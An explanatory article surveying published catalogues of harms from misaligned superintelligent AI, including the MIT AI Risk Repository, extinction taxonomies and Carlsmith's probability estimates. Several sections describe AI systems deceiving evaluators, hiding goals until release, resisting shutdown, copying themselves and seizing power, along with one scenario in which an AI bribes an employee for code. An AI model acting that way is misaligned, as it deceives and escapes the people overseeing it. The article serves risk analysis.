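# Lists of possible harms from misaligned superintelligent AI and how they are assessed

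## What a list of AI harms is, and the terms it uses

A harm list is a published catalogue of ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) might cause damage. Many lists include harms that might come from a misaligned superintelligence, an AI system that is far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work and pursues goals its developers did not intend. The entries are often very short. For example, while building a database of AI risks at MIT for *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) found the entry "Damage to political and economic institutions", which was too broad for them to classify.

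By March 2026 their database held 1,725 entries from 74 documents. For each entry, the team tried to record whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it comes before or after the system's release. They lacked the information to do this for 136 entries. They discarded another 87 because these did not describe a risk. One, for example, read "Governance - Regulation" with no description of how regulation would cause harm.

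A reader who wants to assess a harm also needs to know who acts, what happens next, why nobody stops it, and why the damage lasts. The entry about institutions fits very different answers. A political party might use a language model to flood an election with forged news, so that voters stop trusting the count. Or a finance ministry might hand its budget to an AI system with a badly chosen objective, which hides its errors from the auditors, and the ministry might no longer employ anyone who could take the work back. Different actors cause the harm in these two stories, and a remedy for forged news would not help the ministry. Both stories still lack a reason the damage would last, since a court can annul an election and a ministry can hire new staff.

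*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) requires a separate explanation for each step of a disaster: the initial failure, its spread, the collapse of whatever should have contained it, and the loss of any way to recover. Under this rule, evidence for one step does not count as evidence for the others.

### Where the lists come from

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) traces the worry that humans could lose control of machines to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing later cited. Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the same worry, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped extinction with other disasters that would permanently curtail humanity's potential. The large catalogues came later,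 and all but five of the 74 documents in the MIT database appeared after 2020. Slattery and colleagues excluded book chapters, theses and commentaries, which probably contain much of the older argument, so their count makes the change look more sudden than it was.

### Misalignment, superintelligence and loss of control

A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines the word in nearly the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it more broadly, to mean conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. Harm from an AI system that faithfully serves a dictator therefore counts as misalignment under the broader definition but as misuse under the narrower one.

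An AI system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but didn't make the answers correct more often. Researchers call this goal misspecification, because the feedback rewarded approval, which was an imperfect stand-in for correctness. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent drew the wrong general lesson from its training.

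Definitions of superintelligence vary too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines it as AI that can do any cognitive work at a level "far beyond human level". It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. It notes that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent.

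Definitions of the same harm can differ in how capable they require the AI to be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) collects definitions of loss of control. Some presuppose superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act outside human direction and there is no clear way to regain control, a definition close to the wording of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The 2026 edition instead requires that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sets no condition about recovery.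 A runaway program that nobody could stop for an afternoon might therefore meet the Code's definition but fall well short of the others.

Control and alignment are different properties. Uuk and colleagues point out that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and that safety measures might keep a misaligned one under control, although researchers dispute whether any measures would suffice for a highly capable system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption can make humans lose control even if no AI gains it.

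### Scenarios, mechanisms and threat models

A scenario describes a sequence of events that ends in harm. It need not be a forecast. Its mechanism is the chain of causes that leads from an AI system's actions to that harm. A threat model is a careful account of one mechanism that could lead to catastrophe.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a useful specimen, partly because no machine seizes power in it. Disinformation, cyberattacks, wider access to dangerous weapons and growing inequality make one another worse until the total is catastrophic. Bales splits this into three claims:

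- AI will cause several distinct harms.
- The harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, which he defines, after the philosopher Toby Ord, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

A reader can accept the claim about distinct harms and reject the one about catastrophe. A bare entry offers no such choice.

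Bales also states three assumptions without arguing for them: no single actor dominates the world in the coming decades, change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, and nobody builds an AI agent with unlimited and insatiable aims. His threat model depends on these assumptions and does not cover a world in which one of them fails.

### Three endpoints

An endpoint is the final state a scenario leads to. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three, and each involves a permanent loss.

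| Endpoint | What is gone for good | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every living human | No people |
| Irreversible collapse | The capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization | Humans, possibly many |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity's meaningful influence over its own future, and any realistic way to restore it | Large, healthy and prosperous populations |

Very large disasters can fall short of all three endpoints. Suppose that the AI system running a continent's electricity supply fails in midwinter, and four million people die of cold and hunger. The survivors restart the grid, replace the system and prosecute the company that sold it. This would be one of the worst accidents in history, but humanity would not have reached any of the endpoints. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even a catastrophe that kills billions is not extinction if some people survive.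 A collapse may also last for centuries and still be recoverable, so anyone who claims that a collapse is irreversible has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

Permanent disempowerment can happen without a disaster. For example, governments and firms might hand over decisions one at a time to AI systems that decide faster and usually better than their staff did. Each handover would be sensible, and people would grow richer. Two generations later, parliaments would still sit, but nobody could replace the systems or change their goals. The disempowerment would be permanent if people had no realistic way to regain control.

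People often delegate decisions and keep the means to take them back, so evidence that AI systems make more and more decisions does not by itself show disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki also concede that deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count requires a value judgment.

They express the two routes in a short formula. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, let E be the arrival at any of the three endpoints, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three if C happens. Then:

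P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The paper puts no numbers into the formula. To use invented ones, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance of reaching one of the endpoints afterwards would add half a percentage point to P(E). The last term covers reaching an endpoint without a catastrophe. An analyst who considers only catastrophes has set that term to zero, perhaps without noticing.

The endpoints do not measure suffering, so writers use the term suffering risk, or s-risk, for the risk of a future that contains suffering on an astronomical scale.

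### Possible, plausible and probable

A scenario is possible if nothing we know rules it out. This is probably true of most entries on a harm list, so we learn little from knowing that one is possible. Plausibility is how well the available evidence and reasoning support a scenario, and probability is the chance that it happens. A scenario can be plausible but very improbable, such as an asteroid strike that ends civilization next year, because scientists understand the mechanism well but the chance is tiny.

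Evidence can also be thin for something that is likely. Uuk and colleagues grade the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", but they stress that the label describes flaws in the evidence and does not mean that the risk is unlikely. They grade evidence because exact probabilities would be hard to justify in such a young field. Risk analysts they quote use "plausibility" differently, to mean a combination of likelihood and the strength of the knowledge behind it.

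Bales aims only to show that his scenario is plausible enough to deserve further thought. He compares this to NASA studying how a mission could fail without first proving that it will. That seems a fair standard for choosing what to research. But the more severe the outcome, the less plausible a scenario has to be to meet it, so almost any scenario that ends in extinction could qualify. Uuk and colleagues argue that severity alone is not enough, because a society that tried to guard against every imaginable risk would exhaust its resources. It also has to weigh plausibility and the safeguards available.

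### Cause, event and harm

Lists of AI harms often mix causes, events and harms as though they were the same kind of item. A badly specified goal is a cause, a takeover (in which AI systems seize power from humans) is an event, and deaths and lost institutions are harms.

The MIT database, for example, has two classification schemes, one of which sorts entries into 24 subdomains of hazard and harm. These include "environmental harm", but also "competitive dynamics", which is a reason developers might release unsafe systems, and "governance failure", which is the absence of a barrier. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) criticises the database for this mixing and proposes one taxonomy for harms and another for the sources of risk. Slattery and colleagues do record causes in a separate scheme, and some of the mixing comes from the lists they took their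 entries from.

This confusion distorts any count of risks. A list that counts "misspecified goals", "AI takeover" and "human extinction" as three risks may be counting three stages of one scenario. It is just as easy to undercount by treating "human extinction" as one risk, because several unrelated mechanisms might lead to it, and a safeguard against one could leave the others unaffected.

The term "loss of control" suffers from the same confusion. Stix and colleagues grade it by how badly it affects people and how hard it is to interrupt, on a scale from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control, and their example of the strict kind is human extinction. This grades an event by the harm that follows it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates the event from the harm. It says humans might lose control permanently without extinction or catastrophe, although it expects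 the resulting futures to be poor. This second usage is better for assessing a list because it leaves open what the AI systems would do once nobody could direct them, which is the step that most needs an argument.

### The steps of an assessment

To compile the list, an analyst gathers the entries and merges those that describe the same thing in different words. The analyst then sets out what the entries assume, for instance instrumental convergence, the thesis that resources, continued operation and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Next, the analyst traces the mechanism of each harm from the AI system's first action to the endpoint, including the points at which people could intervene. It makes sense to judge how well the evidence supports each link only after the mechanism has been traced.

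Some links will be missing, and the analyst has to fill them in or mark them as open. Much of this work remains to be done, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of detailed threat modelling among the key gaps in the evidence on loss of control.

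## What the published lists cover

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues maintain, compiles lists made by other people. Its coverage depends on which documents the team found, which it accepted, and how it sorted their contents.

### How the MIT team built its database

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for documents that mentioned AI together with a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". They also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, which brought the total to 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using a program that learned from each decision and moved the records most likely to be relevant to the front. They stopped once they had met most of their other stopping conditions and had seen 50 irrelevant records in a row, leaving 9,343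 records unscreened.

This shortcut can miss important papers. The team already considered four papers essential, and the program's first model ranked one of them several thousand places down the queue. The reviewers noticed, switched to another model, and found the paper almost at once. If they had never heard of the paper, they might not have noticed that it was missing.

The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. It later accepted 31 of another 122 that were recommended to it, for a total of 74. To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of risks across several sectors. The team excluded documents that dealt with only one category of risk, a rule it added after registering its protocol. These criteria favour breadth over depth, so a long study only of how AI might cause extinction would probably be excluded, while a table of short phrases on forty topics could be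 included.

Five team members copied each category, subcategory and description into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording where possible. A heading such as "Privacy risks" and a subheading beneath it count as two entries. If ten documents list job losses, that adds ten entries. The 1,725 entries must therefore cover a much smaller number of different risks.

The database's history also shows how much the total depends on how finely authors divide up the subject. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, from August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents, or about 18 per document. In April 2025 the team added about 600 entries from only nine documents, or about 67 per document. Version 4, from December 2025, covers 74 documents and was still the latest version the initiative listed in August 2026.

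To sort the entries by type of harm, the team started with an existing taxonomy of six areas of risk from language models. They coded a sample of entries, looked at which ones did not fit, and revised the scheme until every relevant entry had a place. Some of the entries that did not fit were about AI systems that fail or act dangerously, so the final scheme has a seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures & limitations". The seven domains are divided into 24 subdomains, which contain 1,506 of the entries.

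One person coded each entry and discussed it with the team when necessary. If an entry suited several subdomains, the coder chose the most relevant one. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether people outside the team would make the same choices.

### What a short phrase leaves out

The database does not record how likely or severe a risk is, or how one risk affects another. It can also leave out how a harm comes about. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), one of the 74 documents, contains a story about fully automated companies that stop needing human customers and use up the world's farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The companies pursue objectives "misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being and existence". But the MIT team filed its entries from this document under weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness,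 with none under misaligned goals or environmental harm.

This may not be an error, because the team coded each risk as its authors presented it, and Critch and Russell organise their risks by who is responsible. But anyone who looked in the environmental subdomain for ways AI might ruin the planet would miss one of the few stories about it.

Misaligned systems have their own subdomain, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It holds about 7% of the coded entries, or roughly a hundred, drawn from 49% of the documents. The team's description starts with faults in training, such as a system learning to exploit loopholes in how its developers score it. The system might then recognise when people are testing it and hide its real objectives until after its release. It might persuade or coerce people into giving it resources, and use these to improve and copy itself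 so that nobody can shut it down.

That is a fairly detailed account of how people could lose control, but the account of what happens to them afterwards consists of phrases such as "permanent and severe harm" and "mass harm". Nearly half of the entries in this subdomain either cover the periods both before and after a system's release or give no clear time.

Few of the 74 source documents are about superintelligence. Only four focus on AGI, and 27 never define the kind of AI they mean. Others start from damage that has already happened. Among the nine documents in the December 2025 update, one classifies 499 reported incidents with generative AI and another uses 135 incidents with chatbots. These documents have a firm basis for their entries, but they cannot include harms that only a much more capable system could cause.

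One exception is a 2025 paper by Chin, added in the same update. It compares six catastrophic risks on seven attributes, such as intent and reach, and models a pathway for each. The six include sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control and environmental risk.

### Lists that sort by intent and responsibility

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, set out to answer people who hear that AI might cause human extinction and ask, "But how?" They consider only futures in which someone or something kills all or almost all humans. They first ask whether anyone intended to kill. If so, they ask whether the intention lay with a state, an institution, individuals or an AI system. This gives five categories, each with a story:

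- Nobody intends to kill. Robots gain legal rights, do nearly all the work and outnumber human voters. Farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops, and most people starve.
- States intend to kill. They guard their borders with drones that automatically retaliate, and each reprisal sets off another. Leaders who try to stop this look weak, so the war spreads until almost everyone is dead.
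- A company intends to kill. Robotics firms and governments are fighting one another, and one desperate firm releases a pathogen, hoping to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails.
- Individuals intend to kill. Small groups who want humanity gone rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have removed its flaws.
- AI systems intend to kill. A social media system that has learned a human-like desire to survive obtains a copy of a more general system. The two take over the internet and, with human allies, win a war. Later they no longer need people to run the economy and harvest the living world, humans included, for materials and fuel.

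Critch and Tsimerman define the categories so that they cover every possible mass killing. A mass killing either involves an intent to kill or it does not, and any such intent must belong to someone. Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal idea of transferred intent, so a killing counts as intentional even if the killer meant to kill only some of those who died. The drone war therefore counts as intentional, although no government in it wants to end humanity. The taxonomy excludes falling birth rates because they don't involve killing.

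The categories cover every culprit, but each has only one story, and many other mechanisms would fit. For example, a state might release a pathogen instead of relying on drones.

The stories also differ in how well they explain the deaths. In the story about robots with legal rights, the reader can follow each step from the price of land to the famine, and can see why people have neither the money nor the votes to prevent it. This story resembles what other writers call gradual disempowerment. In the story about hostile AI, most of the detail is about how the AI gains power, including the bribe that gets an employee to hand over the code. The extermination gets one sentence. The systems seek materials for a new generation of carbon-based machines, but Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why they would get their carbon from living things.

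In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell classify risks by whose actions lead to them, whether those people act as a unit, and whether they act deliberately. They adapt fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method in which engineers start with the failure they want to avoid and divide its possible causes into branches that leave nothing out. They also point out that a complete taxonomy can be useless, such as one that sorts risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They chose to classify risks by responsibility because it suggests where to look for new risks and which policies might help.

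Their tree has six types of risk. In the first, no single person or institution is mainly responsible for the technology that does the damage. They give the 2010 "flash crash" as a real case. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. The other five depend on what a technology's creators intended and how well it serves those intentions.

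The story about automated companies illustrates the first type. Managers adopt software that makes better business decisions than they do, and it gradually replaces them. Companies that keep human staff cannot match the prices of those that don't. The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because it is faster, and eventually they can supply all their own needs. They then have no commercial reason to protect people, who now depend on them for basic necessities. The change is so gradual that people cannot agree on when to stop it.

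Critch and Russell support this with a comparison to the fossil fuel industry, which humans built and now find very hard to regulate or shut down. The comparison makes the political part of the story more believable, but not the physical part, where they do not say which activities would use up the oxygen.

An earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has been criticised for assuming that the creators of an AI system share one intention. Slattery and colleagues at MIT used it as the starting point for their own scheme of causes. They coded about a fifth of their entries as "other", meaning that humans and AI cause the harm together or that the cause is unclear. They accept that assigning a risk to either humans or AI is a simplification.

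### Sources of risk and families of outcomes

Another of the 74 documents, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), sorts risks by source into four categories, which are malicious use, an AI race between companies or countries, organisational risks such as accidents, and rogue AIs. Only the last is mainly about misaligned systems. The MIT team placed the paper's entries in six subdomains covering influence and surveillance, weapons, concentration of power, competitive dynamics, governance failure and misaligned goals.

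Sorting harms by source helps a regulator who needs to know whose behaviour to change. It is less helpful for understanding a particular harm, because one harm can have several sources. For example, a terrorist, a military programme, a careless laboratory or a rogue AI could start a pandemic.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak works backwards from the outcome in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026. He asks readers to imagine that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and groups the possible explanations into five overlapping families:

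- catastrophic misuse
- misalignment and loss of control
- concentration of power in the hands of a few people
- a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries
- a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine and no single event is to blame

Barak separates the families partly because a remedy for one can make another worse, which a list that only adds up the risks would not show. If a government restricts the best models to trusted users, it may stop a terrorist, but it also gives those users power over everyone else.

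He considers a takeover by a scheming AI less likely than the other lists might suggest, although he does not rule it out. He argues that when current models fail at a task, the failure is still related to the task. A model might follow an instruction literally but ignore its intent, or break common-sense limits to finish the task. It does not usually pretend to do the task while secretly working on an unrelated goal. He calls this "bounded misalignment", and infers from it that people can use one AI system to monitor another without expecting the two to collude.

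The argument depends on current models being good evidence about later ones. Barak thinks they are fairly good evidence because some can already carry out long plans. He cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture and whose reasoning summary ran to 125 pages. Others reply that models may already be scheming too well for anyone to notice. Barak grants that testing for scheming will get harder as models improve, and recommends monitoring throughout training so that developers might catch scheming before a model is good at it. He also accepts that bounded misalignment could do great harm in high-stakes work, for instance if AI systems build their own successors and the flaws grow with each generation.

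If things do go badly, Barak guesses that the result will be a hot mess. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and a slowdown in building data centres makes computing power scarce and expensive. After a terrorist attack involving AI, the US government restricts new models to national security and the laboratories' own research. China begins a secret programme. Each side fears the other, and one, believing it has a temporary lead, is tempted to strike first. Misaligned models play only a minor role. Some act outside the laboratories without permission and feed rumours about what they can do.

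### Which harms the lists explain

The table below compares the lists by the kind of harm they include. "Explained" means a list gives a cause and at least one step between the cause and the harm. "Named" means it mentions the harm without such a step. Cultural harm includes damage to shared norms and social trust as well as to creative work. The MIT database has a second row for misaligned systems alone, and the *TASRA* row covers the type of risk for which nobody in particular is responsible.

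| List | Physical | Ecological | Psychological | Cultural | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, all subdomains | Explained: "use weapons to cause mass harm" | Explained: "produce significant greenhouse emissions" | Explained: "could induce psychological distress" | Explained: "could homogenize cultural experiences" | Explained: "the development of a totalitarian regime" |
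| Slattery and colleagues, misaligned systems | Named: "cause mass harm" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named: "evade our control" |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Explained: "most remaining humans die of starvation" | Explained: "harvesting the organic biosphere" | Explained: "generally disempowered and demoralized" | Explained: "normalizes open discussion of simulated acts of destruction" | Explained: "relatively little political power even as a bloc" |
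| *TASRA*, no one responsible | Explained: "humanity simply perishes" | Explained: "arable land, drinking water, atmospheric oxygen" | Absent | Absent | Explained: "unfairly disempowered, both economically and legally" |
| Windows on Theory | Explained: "The temptation to strike first" | Named: "makes Earth uninhabitable for humans" | Named: "quite unsettling to many people" | Named: "harm social cohesion" | Explained: "erode some of the checks and balances" |

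Physical and political harm appear in every row. But in the MIT database, the political harms it explains are mostly things that people do with AI. In its subdomain for disinformation, surveillance and influence, 72% of the entries list humans as the cause and 11% list an AI system. For concentration of power, the figures are 69% and 6%.

The lists cover ecological harm less than they appear to. The MIT subdomain deals with the electricity, water and metals that today's AI industry consumes. The stories by Critch and Tsimerman and in *TASRA* involve much greater destruction, but only as part of what happens to humans, and neither describes the effects on other species. The Windows on Theory essay mentions an uninhabitable Earth, but in Barak's summary of a scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

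The published lists give the least detail on psychological and cultural harm caused by misaligned systems. The MIT team describes people who withdraw from human company in favour of AI, and art that becomes more uniform because models repeat patterns in their training data, but neither harm requires a system with goals of its own. When the team describes misaligned systems, it treats manipulation as a way to get resources and does not discuss how it affects the people manipulated. Critch and Tsimerman mention demoralised workers and a public that grows used to simulated atrocities, but they include ethical problems other than mass killing only where these help to tell a story about it.

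Most entries in the MIT database therefore concern AI in general, or its misuse. The misalignment subdomain holds 7% of the coded entries, and another 5% fall under dangerous capabilities, which either a misaligned system or a malicious person might use. The combined 12% includes entries about systems well short of superintelligence. A few relevant entries are probably coded elsewhere, as the coding of *TASRA* suggests, but they are unlikely to change these shares much. The shorter lists devote a larger share to misaligned systems: one of the four sources in Hendrycks and colleagues' overview, one of Barak's five families, and one of Critch and Tsimerman's five categories, or two if the robots that crowd people out also count.

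Better definitions of the neglected harms exist, but they were written for AI systems already in use. A 2024 taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues defines nine types of harm, including psychological, cultural and political harm. The MIT team placed entries from it in 13 of the 24 subdomains, including overreliance on AI and the cultural devaluation of human effort. It placed none in the domain for AI safety failures, which covers misaligned systems.

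## The assumptions the lists share

Few harm lists state what has to be true for a misaligned superintelligence to do the damage they describe. People state more of these assumptions when they have to defend the idea aloud. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show. They later extended the study to episodes released up to March 2026. For each conclusion a guest reached, the models listed the premises, including unstated ones that the argument needed, and linked them into a chain.

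Fourteen chains, from 12 speakers, lead from misalignment to the end of humanity. The models merged them into four steps:

- AI systems become vastly more capable and pursue goals that don't match human welfare or survival.
- They often develop subgoals that help with those goals, such as self-preservation and getting resources.
- Most possible goals have no place for humans.
- A capable enough system therefore competes with humanity, overrides it or displaces it, which causes extinction or catastrophic harm.

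The last step leaves out how the system gets the means to act, why people fail to stop it, and why nobody recovers. Individual speakers may have covered some of this, since merging drops details, and other chains in the collection do deal with human oversight. Gaps like these are normal. In the first version of the study, about 96% of chains relied on at least one unstated premise, and guests left about half of their causal premises unstated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the later chains and accepted 196 without reservation. The method therefore seems reliable, although podcast guests are not a random sample.

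Once the unstated assumptions are included, the argument rests on seven: the AI is far more capable than humans, it plans over long periods, its goals leave out human welfare, instrumental convergence holds, the AI has access to power, the human response fails, and the outcome is permanent.

### What the system can do and what it aims for

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives physical reasons to think that AI could far exceed human ability. A brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and has neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. A computer can fill a warehouse, and its chips run about ten million times faster than neurons fire. These differences don't show that anyone will build such AI soon. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who expect superintelligence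 soon tend to think AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up dramatically.

The assumption would be false if progress ran into limits. One podcast guest argued that improving one part of a complex system creates a bottleneck somewhere else, that science already uses exponentially more resources to produce steady results, and that self-improving AI would face the same problem. Ten speakers saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, but the interviews go back to 2018, so some of these opinions may be out of date. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require superintelligence, only systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. He also notes that a system could outperform any individual and still lose to a well-equipped organisation.

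Long-term planning means persistently choosing actions to bring about some state of the world. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* explains how a system could do this without human-like desires. The chess computer Deep Blue compared moves by whether they fitted into a plan that ended in checkmate, and it didn't need to love winning. An assistant asked to find a great television at a great price might plan the same way, and its plan could include lying to a seller. Such assistants are useful, so companies have good reason to build them. But Carlsmith thinks collections of specialised systems might do most of the work instead, with no single system that plans.

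Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. As it gets smarter, it gets better at losing, without ever concluding that it should win. By contrast, four podcast guests argued roughly that a very intelligent system would work out for itself that harming people is wrong.

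But the thesis only concerns what is possible. Intelligence and good goals might still go together in practice, a point Carlsmith credits to the philosopher David Chalmers. The claim that most possible goals have no place for humans has a similar weakness, because developers train systems towards goals they want rather than picking goals at random. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why training would go wrong.

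In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky gives one reason to expect AI systems to develop bad goals, which is a form of goal misspecification. When a rater is mistaken, an answer that fits the mistake scores better than an honest one, so over time training favours deception. Karnofsky assumes that developers train systems by trial and error and take no specific measures against this problem. If they found a way to reward honesty that didn't depend on raters being right, this reason would no longer apply.

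### Why almost any goal might favour power

Instrumental convergence explains why a goal that has nothing to do with people could still endanger them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that even an AI system with a random goal would probably acquire resources. Suppose a system's only goal is to keep a museum at 20 degrees. It will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It can also never be certain of succeeding, so each extra power supply raises its chances a little, and the goal sets no limit on how many are enough. Bostrom calls the extreme result "infrastructure profusion", in which a superintelligence builds so many mines and power plants that Earth becomes uninhabitable.

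The argument fails if the goal has a limit, or if getting more resources hinders the goal more than it helps. A system that has to finish by Friday, or that loses points for every watt it uses, has little reason to build power stations. Even if seeking power would be useful, a system that expects people to catch it may do better by cooperating. Sienicki and Sienicki deny that every capable AI must seek power, and say that it depends on the system and its constraints. AI systems have resisted shutdown in researchers' tests, but those tests don't settle whether this would happen in ordinary use.

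Five podcast guests objected that people seek dominance because natural selection favoured it, whereas AI systems have no such history. This is a good objection to the claim that intelligence brings a desire for power, but it doesn't answer instrumental convergence, because the museum system sought power only as a means to its goal.

### Power, resistance and recovery

A system with a plan still needs the means to carry it out. Carlsmith lists money, computing power, automated factories, hacking, and people the system pays, persuades or threatens. A system could also gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful services. Amadori and colleagues add that organisations may hand over authority themselves because they fear falling behind competitors. It is harder to explain how a system would get the means it needs when it has to build things, because experiments and construction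 take time, a chip factory costs billions of dollars, and large projects are hard to hide.

The lists also assume that people fail to stop the system. Karnofsky argues that companies will correct only the bad behaviour they detect, so training will reward whatever they miss, including patience and concealment. Competition may also keep companies that see the danger from being cautious. Carlsmith points out that a company using a safer but more expensive method will fall behind less careful rivals.

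He also expects smaller failures to come first, such as an AI system that steals money. These could lead to recalls, new laws or bans, much as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. Other people doubt that operators will lose control. Amadori and colleagues call one such view the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect superintelligence about as soon as those who predict extinction do, but they worry about which country gets it first.

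Finally, the loss has to be permanent. A system with long-term goals would have reason to resist removal and keep increasing its power, and it might have made more copies of itself than people could destroy. One podcast guest replied that AI depends on infrastructure that humans run, so if civilization collapsed, the AI would stop running, while some humans would survive. A system could wait until robots were able to run the power stations, but this would give people more time to notice.

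Truong and colleagues analyse a disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy that is mostly about these last two assumptions. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could make failures recoverable. Yampolskiy thinks humanity would get no second chance. Neither regards extinction as acceptable. In the wider debate on existential risk, guests also disagreed about causes and forecasts more often than the mix of premises in their arguments would predict, and about facts and values less often.

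### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith built an argument from similar assumptions and assigned a probability to each premise to estimate how likely power-seeking AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considers systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last two columns change one premise and keep Carlsmith's values for the others.

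| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Final result if this premise were certain | Final result if it were 10 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
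| Some systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 4.6% |

The product of the probabilities Carlsmith assigns to his premises is 5.1%, which he rounds to about 5%. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the premises.

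The two premises at 40% matter most because they have the most room to rise. If both were certain, the result would be 32%. Someone certain that developers could build these systems and would want to, but who otherwise agreed with Carlsmith, would get 9.9%. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment is and whether a serious failure would become a total one.

On alignment, Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions. He is less sure about the difficulty of building one that behaves well under the conditions it will actually meet. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless the system deceives its testers. On disempowerment, he points out that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the defeat of humanity, though he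 adds that a world that had let things get that bad would already be in serious trouble.

The premise about disempowerment uses one number to cover three assumptions: that AI gains access to power, that the human response fails, and that the disempowerment is permanent. The 14 podcast chains omit all three.

Carlsmith does not put much weight on the exact figures. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

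### The dispute over multiplying premises

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises gives too low an answer, an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People are reluctant to say that anything is nearly certain, so each extra premise pulls the total down too far. If six premises each deserve a probability of 95%, the correct total is 74%, but a cautious person who gives each one 80% will get 26%.

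People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Someone who vividly pictured a world in which AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite every warning, might give the next premise a probability much higher than 40%.

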